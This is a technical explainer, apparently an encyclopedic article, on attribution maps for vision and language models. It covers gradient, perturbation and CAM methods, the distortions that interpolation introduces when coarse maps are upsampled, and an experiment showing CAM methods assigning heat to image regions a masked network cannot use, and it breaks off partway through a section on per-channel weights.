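# Resolution, interpolation and leakage artifacts in attribution maps for vision and language models

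## Attribution maps and the grids they are computed on

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and software lays the scores over the picture as a heatmap. For a text, the parts are words or fragments of words. Researchers and engineers use these maps to find out what a neural network relied on when it labelled an image or chose a next word. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from imaging, where a map could show the doctor which part of the image contributed to the prediction.

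An attribution map can look more precise than the computation behind it. Many methods compute scores at positions inside the network, where the grid is much coarser than the image, and then enlarge the result to full size, so a heatmap with 50,176 pixels may be based on 49 scores. Other methods compute a separate score for every pixel, but those scores can contain patterns that come from the network's architecture or its training data. In both cases, the map can highlight pixels or words that had no influence on the output.

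### Scores from gradients

Suppose a network takes an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_N)$ and produces a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers $R^c_1,\dots,R^c_N$, where $R^c_i$ is the contribution of input feature $x_i$ to $S_c$. Arranging these numbers in the shape of the input gives an attribution map.

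Ancona and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "contribution". A local attribution describes how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, while a global attribution describes the feature's effect compared with a baseline, such as the feature's absence. In their example, investing $x_1$ and $x_2$ in two funds yields a capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ after ten years. The second investment has the larger local attribution because it returns far more per unit of money. But if someone has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first has the larger global attribution, since it accounts for 1,050 of the total and the second for 100. Two correct maps of the same prediction can therefore disagree because one is local and the other global.

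The input gradient is the simplest local method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. The map takes the largest derivative over the three colour channels $k$ of each pixel:

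$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so evidence for the class and evidence against it look the same.

Gradient times input multiplies the signed gradient by the feature's value, $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate goes wrong where the function flattens out. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, but the slope at $x=2$ is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input assign $x$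 an attribution of zero there.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, Integrated Gradients scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Completeness gives the scores a unit, since each one is a share of a known total, but it does not guarantee that the shares are assigned to the right pixels.

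### Scores from changing the input

Perturbation methods alter the input directly instead of computing a gradient. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face. For a single feature, the attribution is $R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i=0]})$, the drop in the score for class $c$ when feature $i$ is set to zero.

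Occlusion scores can be read directly as causal effects, at least for the change actually made, which makes occlusion a natural benchmark for the other methods. But its resolution depends on the chosen size of the occluded region. When Ancona and colleagues occluded one image with squares of different sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. A small square may remove too little to affect a network that can infer the missing part from its surroundings.

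RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many regions at once. It multiplies the image $I$ by $N$ random masks $M_1,\dots,M_N$, records the class score for each masked image, and gives pixel $\lambda$ the weighted average

$$R(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} S_c(I \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel scores highly if the network tends to do well when that pixel is visible. The masks themselves start as small grids of zeros and ones, which RISE enlarges with bilinear interpolation (blending between neighbouring values) and shifts by a random number of pixels. So even a method that treats the network as a sealed box can have a coarse grid built in. There is one difference from stretching a finished map, which is that the blended masks really do dim the image the network receives.

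### From pixels to a 7×7 grid

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a feature map or channel, and later layers apply more filters to those grids. The stride is the number of positions a filter moves at each step, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the grid. Pooling also shrinks the grid by replacing each small neighbourhood with one number, which is the largest value in max pooling and the mean in average pooling. Halving a 224×224 image five times gives grids that are 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions on each side. Each position in the 7×7 grid corresponds to a block of 32×32 = 1,024 pixels in the image.

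A coarse map is a map on such a grid. A cell is one position in that map, together with the block of pixels it covers. Upsampling turns the coarse map into one value per pixel.

A cell can depend on more of the input than the block beneath it. The receptive field of an internal position is the part of the input that can influence it, and receptive fields overlap. Zeiler and Fergus's network begins with a 7×7 filter with stride 2, followed by max pooling over 3×3 neighbourhoods, again with stride 2. After these steps, neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart, but each depends on a square 11 pixels wide. Further layers widen the square. Drawing a deep cell's score over its own block is therefore a convention, which is reasonable if the middle of the receptive field dominates, but the arithmetic does not guarantee that it does.

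Grad-CAM is the best-known method that works on such a grid. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of a convolutional layer, usually the last, and compute one weight per channel by averaging the gradient over all $Z$ positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

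Each channel's weight measures how much the class score depends on the whole channel, and its feature map supplies the location. ReLU then removes positions where the weighted sum is negative, because these probably belong to other classes. *GRALIS* (2026) treats the ReLU as a display heuristic and notes that Grad-CAM does not satisfy completeness, so its values are not shares of the class score. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map had 14×14 cells. They enlarged it to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation before combining it with a finer gradient map. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (September 2026) still teaches essentially the same method, including upsampling the heatmap to fit the image.

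*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a trade-off between shallow and deep layers. Shallow layers give finer maps, of around 56×56, but these maps respond to edges and textures, tend to be noisy and separate the classes poorly. Deep layers hold the information about what an object is, but their grids are coarse.

### Patches and tokens

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token, a vector of numbers that the network processes as one unit. With patches of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 image becomes 14×14 = 196 tokens. A larger input gives a larger grid. In *PixelUp* (2026), inputs 224, 448 and 896 pixels wide give grids 14, 28 and 56 positions wide, so each patch is still 16 pixels wide but covers less of the scene. Several newer designs gradually merge tokens and end with the same grid size as convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability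 Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found a final 7×7 grid in the hierarchical transformers they tested at 224×224.

| Where the scores sit, for a 224×224 image | Grid | Pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 224×224 | 1 |
| Shallow convolutional layer | 56×56 | 16 |
| Vision transformer with 16-pixel patches | 14×14 | 256 |
| Last layer after five halvings | 7×7 | 1,024 |

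Tokens exchange information through attention. Each position computes a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A residual connection adds this sum to what the position already held, so both are carried forward. After several layers, a position can hold a lot of information from elsewhere in the input, but its label, such as "patch 37" or the word "cabinet", still refers only to the patch or word it started from.

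Language models work the same way, with text as input. Their tokens are often subwords, pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and in the usual design each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how the image methods apply to text. Each token enters as a vector $x_i$ with many dimensions, so a method has to combine many derivatives into one score per token. If $f_w$ is the model's score for the next token $w$, the gradient method uses the length of the vector $\nabla_{x_i} f_w$. Gradient times input uses the dot product $\nabla_{x_i} f_w \cdot x_i$, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path as before. The counterpart of occlusion deletes token $i$ and records the change in $f_w$.

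None of these text methods needs upsampling, because they score the tokens that the model received. But readers want scores for words, sentences or passages, which are larger than tokens, so the analyst has to decide how to combine the token scores.

### The usual tests

Two kinds of test recur in this literature. Faithfulness tests measure how well a map matches the real effect of each input part on the model. The other kind compares the map with where people say the object is.

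Deletion and insertion, from Petsiuk and colleagues, belong to the first kind. For deletion, the experimenter sets pixels to a constant value, starting with those of highest attribution, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good map makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) combines the two by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Both curves depend on the map only through its ranking of the pixels.

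*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of the map falls on an annotated object of the right class. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses. The original rules widened each object's region by 15 pixels to make the comparison fairer to low-resolution maps, some only 7 positions across.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, extended the game to the whole map. Their energy-based version, which *SS-CAM* (2020) also uses, computes the share of the total attribution that lies inside the object's bounding box:

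$$\text{proportion} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{box}} L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{box}} L^c_{ij} + \sum_{(i,j)\notin \text{box}} L^c_{ij}}$$

On 500 images in which the object filled at most half the frame, Grad-CAM placed 48.1% of its attribution inside the object's bounding box. Score-CAM, a related method that weights channels by masking the image instead of using gradients, placed 63.7% there. Both kinds of test have flaws, and box-based tests are limited because attribution outside the box may be correct.

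### When attribution is spurious

Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses the road to recognise a car. A faithful map should mark the road, but a test based on the car's bounding box will penalise it for doing so. A map that looks wrong to a person is therefore weak evidence against the attribution method, because the model may rely on features a person would not expect.

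The claim that an attribution is spurious is testable only if it means that the highlighted part of the input had no effect on the output. The general term for such attribution is leakage. Sundararajan and colleagues state as an axiom that a variable's attribution is always zero if the function does not depend on that variable. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists the same condition under its older name, Dummy.

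*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) made an early attempt to test whether gradients reflect importance by removing parts of an image. In a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera, so either the network used those regions or the gradient was a poor measure of importance. When parts of the image to the left of the camera and above it were blacked out and the gradient was recomputed, most of the high-gradient pixels were still outside the camera. The paper concluded that gradients do not reflect importance. This result is at least suggestive, because the blank areas had little left to contribute.

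However, removing one part of an input at a time can miss parts that matter. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1. Deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both changes the output, so neither is irrelevant. A part should count as having no effect only if changing it makes no difference even when other parts are changed too. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that the score may drop after removal because a blacked-out image is unlike anything in the training data, not because the removed part mattered. In the cleanest experiments, researchers avoid both problems by building a model that cannot use some region, so any attribution there is an error.

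Misplaced attribution has several sources, and they call for different remedies:

- Interpolation. A hot cell lies next to a cold one, and bilinear upsampling blends the two, which puts heat on pixels of the cold cell.
- Averaging inside the method. Suppose a channel has activation 2 at two positions, with gradient 1 at one of them and 0 at the other. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and gives both positions a score of 1, although the score does not respond to the channel at the second position. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found heat of this sort in an image region that their masked network could not use.
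- Aliasing in gradients. Layers that skip or select positions leave a regular grid in the gradient map. Muzellec and colleagues observed a checkerboard in the gradients of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, after max pooling.
- Feature leakage, the subject of *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). If the telling object sits in the top half of some training images and the bottom half of others, the gradient for an image with the object on top can also mark the empty bottom half.
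- Token mixing. In "The keys to the cabinet are", attention may carry information about "keys" into the position of "cabinet". A method that scores a late layer can then credit "cabinet" with evidence that came from "keys".

One heatmap can contain more than one of these errors. Grad-CAM averages gradients, and its user then upsamples the resulting coarse map, so a high value at a pixel in the final heatmap could come from either step. If the coarse map is zero in the cell under that pixel, the value came from interpolation.

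## What interpolation does to a coarse map

When a 7×7 map is enlarged to 224×224 pixels, interpolation produces 99.9% of the values in the final picture, as Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS*. The usual interpolation methods come from image processing, where they are used to enlarge photographs. How well they suit attribution maps depends on what the coarse values mean and how importance varies within each cell, but the coarse map does not show that variation.

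### What the sampling theorem requires

The classical justification for interpolation is the sampling theorem, which Shannon (1949) set out in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*. Suppose a function contains no frequencies higher than $W$. Then its values at points $1/(2W)$ apart determine the whole function, including everything between those points. The intuition is that such a function cannot change to a substantially new value in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency, so samples at that spacing miss nothing. With samples a distance $T$ apart, the reconstruction is

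$$f(x)=\sum_{k} f(kT)\,\operatorname{sinc}\!\left(\frac{x}{T}-k\right),\qquad \operatorname{sinc}(t)=\frac{\sin \pi t}{\pi t}$$

For cells 32 pixels wide, the condition is that the true fine map has no component with a wavelength shorter than 64 pixels. Nothing in a neural network ensures this. A classifier may rely on an eye 8 pixels wide or on the sharp outline of a wing, and a map of either would contain much finer components. Shannon's result implies that only one function meeting the condition passes through the samples, but infinitely many functions that don't meet it also pass through them.

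Engineers rarely meet the theorem's conditions either. Eldar and Michaeli (2008) note in *Beyond Bandlimited Sampling* that natural signals are almost never band-limited and that real devices usually average a signal over a small neighbourhood instead of reading it at a point. If we know only that a signal is smooth in some general sense, we often cannot distinguish it from other smooth signals by its samples.

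The same ambiguity is severe in attribution maps. If each coarse value is the average over its cell, a 7×7 map puts 49 constraints on 50,176 pixel values, which leaves 50,127 degrees of freedom. A cell with an average of 1 could contain 1,024 pixels that each score 1, or an 8×8-pixel eye that scores 16 per pixel while the rest of the cell scores 0.

In *Attribution Upsampling should Redistribute, Not Interpolate*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) give an example with images of a square, a triangle and a circle, using a network they constrained during training so that they knew which regions should matter. Those regions differed between the images, but the upsampled maps were identical. The paper attributes this to interpolation, but bilinear upsampling never turns two different 7×7 maps into the same picture. The three coarse maps must therefore already have been the same, apart perhaps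 from overall brightness. The detail was lost before upsampling, so no method that uses only the coarse map could have recovered it.

### Four kernels

The common upsampling methods all spread each cell's value over nearby pixels and add up the results. If $a_k$ is the value of cell $k$ and $x_k$ is the cell's centre, then along one row of pixels

$$\tilde A(x)=\sum_k a_k\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-x_k}{32}\right)$$

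The function $\varphi$ is the kernel, and its argument $t$ is the distance from the cell's centre, measured in cells. In two dimensions, the weight is the horizontal kernel times the vertical one.

Nearest-neighbour upsampling uses a box function, with $\varphi(t)=1$ for $|t|<\tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere, so every pixel takes the value of its own cell. This is correct if importance is uniform within each cell and jumps at the edges.

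Bilinear upsampling uses a tent, $\varphi(t)=\max(0,\,1-|t|)$. It is right if importance changes along a straight line from one cell centre to the next.

Bicubic upsampling joins cubic curves, with a parameter $a$ that controls their shape:

$$\varphi(t)=\begin{cases}(a+2)|t|^3-(a+3)|t|^2+1 & |t|\le 1\\[2pt] a|t|^3-5a|t|^2+8a|t|-4a & 1<|t|<2\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Pillow sets the bicubic kernel parameter to $a=-0.5$, while PyTorch uses $a=-0.75$ by default. Bicubic upsampling suits a surface whose slope is continuous from cell to cell.

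The sinc function in Shannon's formula decays too slowly for practical use, so Lanczos upsampling approximates it. The common version is $\varphi(t)=\operatorname{sinc}(t)\,\operatorname{sinc}(t/3)$ for $|t|<3$ and 0 beyond. Of the four methods, Lanczos relies most directly on the assumption that the fine map is band-limited.

All four kernels equal 1 at $t=0$ and 0 at every other whole number, so the enlarged map agrees with the coarse map at the cell centres. Elsewhere, its values depend on the kernel.

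### A single hot cell

Take a coarse map that is 1 in one cell and 0 in all the others, and look first at a single row of pixels. Nearest-neighbour upsampling gives the 32 pixels of the hot cell a score of 1 each, for a total of 32. Bilinear upsampling draws a tent 64 pixels wide, which falls to zero only at the centres of the two neighbouring cells. The share that stays inside the hot cell is

$$\int_{-1/2}^{1/2}(1-|t|)\,dt=\frac34$$

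In one dimension, 24 of the 32 units stay in the hot cell and 4 go to each neighbour. In two dimensions, the hot cell keeps $(3/4)^2$, or 56.25%. Of 1,024 units, 576 stay in the hot cell, 96 go to each of the four cells beside it and 16 go to each of the four diagonal ones. The remaining 43.75% falls on pixels of cells that scored zero. This leakage, caused by a kernel that reaches past the edge of a cell, is called boundary bleeding.

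Thresholding does not cleanly undo the bleeding. Keeping only pixels above half the maximum leaves about 61% of the hot cell, because interpolation lowers its corners to a quarter of the maximum. Lowering the threshold to a fifth of the maximum produces a region nearly twice the size of the cell.

An isolated hot cell is an extreme case. Write $M_k$ for the cell total, the sum of the attribution over all pixels of cell $k$, before upsampling and $\tilde M_k$ for the total afterwards. Along one row, bilinear upsampling gives

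$$\tilde M_k=M_k+\tfrac18\left(M_{k-1}-2M_k+M_{k+1}\right)$$

The term in brackets is zero where the map is flat or rises at a constant rate, since the cell gains as much from one neighbour as it loses to the other. Peaks lose attribution and the hollows between them gain it. The sum over the whole map does not change, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

Buono and colleagues prove that any kernel with weight across a cell boundary changes the cell totals of at least one map. They place attribution just outside a cell whose total is zero. The kernel spreads some of it to a pixel inside, so the total is no longer zero.

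### Ringing, clipping and rescaling

For $1<|t|<2$ the bicubic kernel equals $a(|t|-1)(|t|-2)^2$, which is negative because $a$ is. Its minimum, at $|t|=4/3$, is $4a/27$, or about −0.074 for $a=-0.5$ and −0.111 for $a=-0.75$. The enlarged map therefore dips below zero about 43 pixels from the centre of the single hot cell, well inside the neighbouring cells. On a signed map, a reader would take these dips for evidence against the class, although the coarse map contains no such evidence.

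The kernel also overshoots. If two neighbouring cells score 1 and the cells around them score 0, the highest point along the row is on their shared border, at 1.125 for $a=-0.5$ and 1.19 for $a=-0.75$. For a 2×2 block of hot cells, the peak is at the corner where they meet and reaches 1.27 or 1.41. This would affect the pointing game, which uses only the highest point of a map. *Sampling and interpolation for biomedical imaging* (Unser, 2006) lists such oscillations, known as ringing, among the limitations of Shannon's approach. Lanczos upsampling rings more, because its kernel falls to about −0.147 and then rises to about +0.031.

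| Kernel | Share of total left in the hot cell, one dimension | Two dimensions | Lowest kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Bilinear | 75% | 56.25% | 0 |
| Bicubic, $a=-0.5$ | 84% | 70% | −0.074 |
| Bicubic, $a=-0.75$ | 85% | 73% | −0.111 |
| Lanczos | about 86% | about 75% | −0.147 |

The bicubic and Lanczos shares overstate how much of the heat stays in the hot cell, because negative values outside the cell cancel part of the positive heat there. Heatmap software often clips negative values to zero, which removes the cancellation. After clipping, the bicubic map's total is 18% too high for $a=-0.5$ and 28% too high for $a=-0.75$. The hot cell's share drops to 60% and 57% respectively, barely above the bilinear share.

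Other software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the difference between the maximum and minimum. If the lowest value is −0.111 and the highest is 1, every pixel that should be zero now scores 0.1, which adds a faint tint to the whole image. On a 7×7 grid, the hot cell ends up with only about 13% of the total attribution, so a coarse map that had all its attribution in one cell would score very poorly on a test based on the share of attribution inside a box. Rescaling also removes the unit, so a map that explains a large change in the output can look the same as one that explains a tiny change.

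Buono and colleagues measured the average error in cell totals for VGG16, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The error was 0.123 for bilinear interpolation, 0.865 for bicubic and 0.021 for Lanczos. Interpolation therefore changes cell totals in practice, but the ranking is odd. For a single hot cell, bicubic upsampling should misplace somewhat less than bilinear, yet its measured error was seven times larger. Something besides the kernels probably contributed, perhaps clipping or rescaling.

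### Where the cell centres go

Even with the same kernel, two programs can draw the same coarse map in different places. Number the pixels in a row $i=0,\dots,223$ and let $u$ be the matching position on the coarse grid, with whole numbers at the cell centres. The two main conventions are

$$u=\frac{7}{224}\left(i+\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac12\quad\text{(half-pixel)},\qquad u=\frac{6}{223}\,i\quad\text{(corner-aligned)}$$

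The half-pixel convention puts each coarse value in the middle of its own block, so the first is at pixel 15.5 and the next at 47.5. Corner alignment places the first and last values at the edges of the image and spaces the rest evenly, about 37 pixels apart. The middle value stays where it was, but the others move outwards, by 5 pixels next to the centre and by 15.5 pixels, almost half a cell, at the edge. In PyTorch, the `align_corners` option switches between the two.

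The shift adds to the bleeding. Suppose the second cell in a row is hot, so that its block covers pixels 32 to 63. With corner alignment, its peak is at pixel 37, close to the block's left edge. Bilinear upsampling then leaves 60% of the attribution in the cell instead of 75% and puts 36% in the cell to its left. If the hot cell is in the second row and the second column, only 36% stays inside it. Corner alignment also makes the map's overall sum wrong, because it spreads each interior value over a wider tent.

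A third convention, $u=7i/224$, appears in some older software and shifts the entire map up and to the left by 15.5 pixels. Unlike bleeding, misalignment is simple to fix, because the half-pixel formula places each value at the center of its grid cell.

### Samples, averages and totals

Whether an enlarged map is correct depends on what its coarse values measure. A value can be a point sample (the importance at the cell's centre), an average density (the mean importance per pixel across the cell), or a total (the combined contribution of all the cell's pixels).

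If the coarse values are point samples, the enlarged map should match them at the centres. All four kernels do this, and the choice between them depends on how smooth the fine map is likely to be.

If the coarse values are cell averages, averaging the enlarged map over a cell should return that cell's coarse value. Unser's 2000 survey *Sampling* calls a reconstruction consistent if measuring it again would return the original measurements. Nearest-neighbour upsampling is consistent in this sense, but bilinear upsampling is not, because it lowers the average over the single hot cell from 1 to 0.5625.

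Unser describes how to correct this by adjusting the coarse values before interpolating. In the one-row example, the hot cell's value rises to 1.41, its neighbours' values fall to −0.24, and cells further out change less. Bilinear interpolation then gives the right average in every cell. But the neighbours average zero only because positive values near the hot cell cancel negative ones further away. If attribution cannot be negative, a cell that averages zero must be zero at every pixel, so any smoothing has to take place inside the hot cell.

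An analyst also has to divide each region's total score by the number of pixels in the region. If hiding a 32×32 square lowers the class score by 3, that 3 is the total for the square. Giving each pixel a score of 3 would raise the total to 3,072, whereas an equal split gives each pixel about 0.003. On a regular grid, the division changes only the scale, so a single heatmap looks the same, but it matters when an analyst combines maps from different grids.

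Interpolation can give a coarse map too much weight when it is averaged with finer ones. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) applies gradient times input to activations inside the network and sums the results at each position. In a copy of ResNet50 retrained without bias terms (constants that layers add to their outputs), the scores for a photograph of a gazelle summed to 20.2 at every layer, which was also the class score. A 7×7 layer therefore divides 20.2 among 49 positions, while a 112×112 layer divides it among 12,544. Enlarging both maps to 224×224 and averaging them, without first dividing each score by the number of pixels its cell covers, would give the 7×7 layer 256 times as much weight as the 112×112 layer. Grabska-Barwińska avoided this imbalance by rescaling each layer's map to between 0 and 1 before averaging, but the rescaled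 scores no longer sum to the class score.

Grad-CAM's values are not shares of the class score, so they fit none of the three readings exactly, and drawing them as densities is a convention.

### How geographers share out totals

Mapmakers encountered boundary bleeding long before anyone drew attribution maps. A census reports how many people live in each county, and a mapmaker who wants a smooth map of population density may assign each county's figure to its central point and interpolate. The geographer Waldo Tobler objects to this shortcut in his lecture slides, *Geographical Interpolation*, because it can move people from one county to another and so change the county totals.

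Tobler published an alternative in 1979 under the name pycnophylactic, or volume-preserving, interpolation. Gastner, Miaji and Singhania (2022), in *Smooth Pycnophylactic Interpolation Produced by Density-Equalising Map Projections*, define its goal as a smooth, non-negative function whose integral over each unit equals the reported figure. In Tobler's version, smooth means having small slopes overall. With $C_k$ for unit $k$ and $M_k$ for its total, the problem is

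$$\min_{A\ge 0}\iint\left[\left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial y}\right)^2\right]dx\,dy\quad\text{subject to}\quad\iint_{C_k}A\,dx\,dy=M_k\ \text{ for every }k$$

The computation first lays a fine grid over the map and spreads each county's people evenly across the cells in that county. It then moves each grid value towards the average of its neighbours, corrects the values to restore each county's original total, and repeats. Tobler compares this to smoothing blocks of coloured clay with a spatula without letting any clay cross from one block to another. The method also works on image grids. In one of Tobler's examples, a 20×14 image becomes an 80×56 image with the same total.

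Tobler reports a comparison that Wolf Rase made with data for German planning regions. Eleven point-based methods that interpolated on a grid missed the regions' true totals by 10% to 17% on average, and by more than 900% in the worst regions. The volume-preserving method missed by 1.9% on average and by 364% at worst. In theory its error should be zero, so the remaining error presumably comes from approximating irregular regions on a grid. One point-based method that repeatedly subdivided a mesh of triangles had an even lower average error, 0.6%, but its worst error was above 4,000%.

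Preserving totals does not reveal the true fine map. *Reconstructing population density surfaces from areal data* compares Tobler's method with a statistical one, area-to-point kriging, on 18 census tracts in Ann Arbor. Both surfaces add up to the tract figures, so the totals alone cannot show which is more accurate. Tobler's method chooses the smoothest surface, on the assumption that neighbouring places have similar densities because people tend to congregate. There is less reason to expect similar neighbouring values in an attribution map, because a classifier may rely on a thin outline and ignore everything beside it.

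Mapmakers use additional information when they have it. For example, if an aerial photograph shows a lake, Tobler suggests redrawing the units to exclude it and setting its population to zero. The redistribution method of Buono and colleagues works similarly, using image segments as the additional information.

### Is the blur harmless?

For some purposes, the effects of interpolation matter little to people who know that heatmaps are coarse. Bilinear upsampling with half-pixel alignment keeps the highest point in the hottest cell, so a viewer who only wants to know whether the network responded to the dog or the ball will usually get the right answer.

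Smooth interpolation hides the size of the map's original cells, which a viewer would need to know to correct for the blur. Nearest-neighbour upsampling leaves the cells visible as blocks, so anyone can see how large they are. After bilinear upsampling, a soft patch of heat 64 pixels wide could come from a single 32-pixel cell or from a fine map of an object with vague edges.

Evaluation software doesn't account for the coarseness of the map. Suppose one isolated cell scores 1 and another, far away, scores 0.4. After bilinear upsampling, pixels just outside the first cell score up to 0.48, even though their own cells scored zero. A deletion test, which removes pixels in order of attribution, will remove some of these pixels before any in the cell that scored 0.4.

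Grabska-Barwińska found that the choice of upsampling can change the outcome of a comparison between attribution maps. The experiment removed pixels from an image, starting with those the map ranked least important, until VGG16 changed its classification. It then compared the amount removed with the amount removed using a map from a different image. Replacing bilinear upsampling with another routine, labelled linear, reduced the measured advantage of the correct map by about half. The maps from internal layers then did worse than a simple gradient map, which most of them had beaten with bilinear upsampling.

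Smoothness can also raise a map's score without making the map more accurate. In the same study, smoother maps disturbed the network less even when they belonged to a different image and so could not have marked the right places. A blurred map may therefore do well on a perturbation test partly because the test removes pixels in large, soft-edged patches, which disturb the network less than scattered holes.

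## Heat on image regions the model cannot see

Bilinear upsampling moves heat only into neighbouring cells, so boundary bleeding cannot explain a hot patch several cells away from anything the model used. Grad-CAM maps can contain such patches. The clearest evidence that they can be leakage comes from networks in which some pixels have no path to the output.

### A network with its lower rows cut off

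Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16, in which the convolutional layers feed several fully connected layers (layers with a separate weight for every input). They removed the last max-pooling step, which left 256 final feature maps of 14×14 positions each. In the first fully connected layer, they set the weights for the lower nine rows of these maps to zero and kept them at zero during training, so only the upper five rows could affect the classification.

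Because receptive fields overlap, those five rows depend on much more than the top of the image. The researchers traced the connections back layer by layer and found that only the bottom 54 pixel rows (171 to 224), or 24% of the image, had no path to the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the cut.

The team then made two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen band. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This leaves an obvious seam, so for STACK-GEN they prompted an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the results to put one animal mostly in the band. The test is demanding because two animals of the same class tend to activate the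 same channels.

If $\Lambda$ is the upsampled map, the error measure is

$$\mu(\Lambda)=\frac{\lVert \Lambda_{171:224}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. This is not the share of attribution in the band. A perfectly even map would place 24% of its attribution there but would have $\mu=\sqrt{54/224}$, or 0.49. The table gives the average of $\mu$ multiplied by 100.

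| Method | How it weights a channel | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average gradient, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Class score after masking the image with the channel | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in class score without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
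| Opti-CAM | Numerical optimisation | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Dominant pattern in the activations | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at every position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Seven of the eight methods put heat on pixels that could not have affected the output. EigenCAM did slightly worse than a uniform map would, which is less surprising because it ignores the class score. Grad-CAM's error varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a 2025 conference version by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, gives the same figures.

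### Too far away for interpolation

Each row of the 14×14 map covers 16 pixel rows, so the five rows in use cover pixel rows 1 to 80. The fifth is centred at 72.5. A bilinear kernel reaches one cell beyond that centre, to 88.5, so pixel row 88 is the last that can receive heat from the rows in use. The HiResCAM maps match this calculation exactly and are blank from row 89 down.

The unseen band starts 82 rows below that point. Even a Lanczos kernel, which reaches three cells, would stop at about row 120. With bilinear upsampling, heat in the band can come only from rows 11 to 14 of the coarse map, none of which the network uses. The error was therefore in the coarse map before upsampling.

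### One weight for a whole channel

Like Grad-CAM, most of these methods give each channel a single weight, even though the channel may affect the network's output at some locations and not at others.

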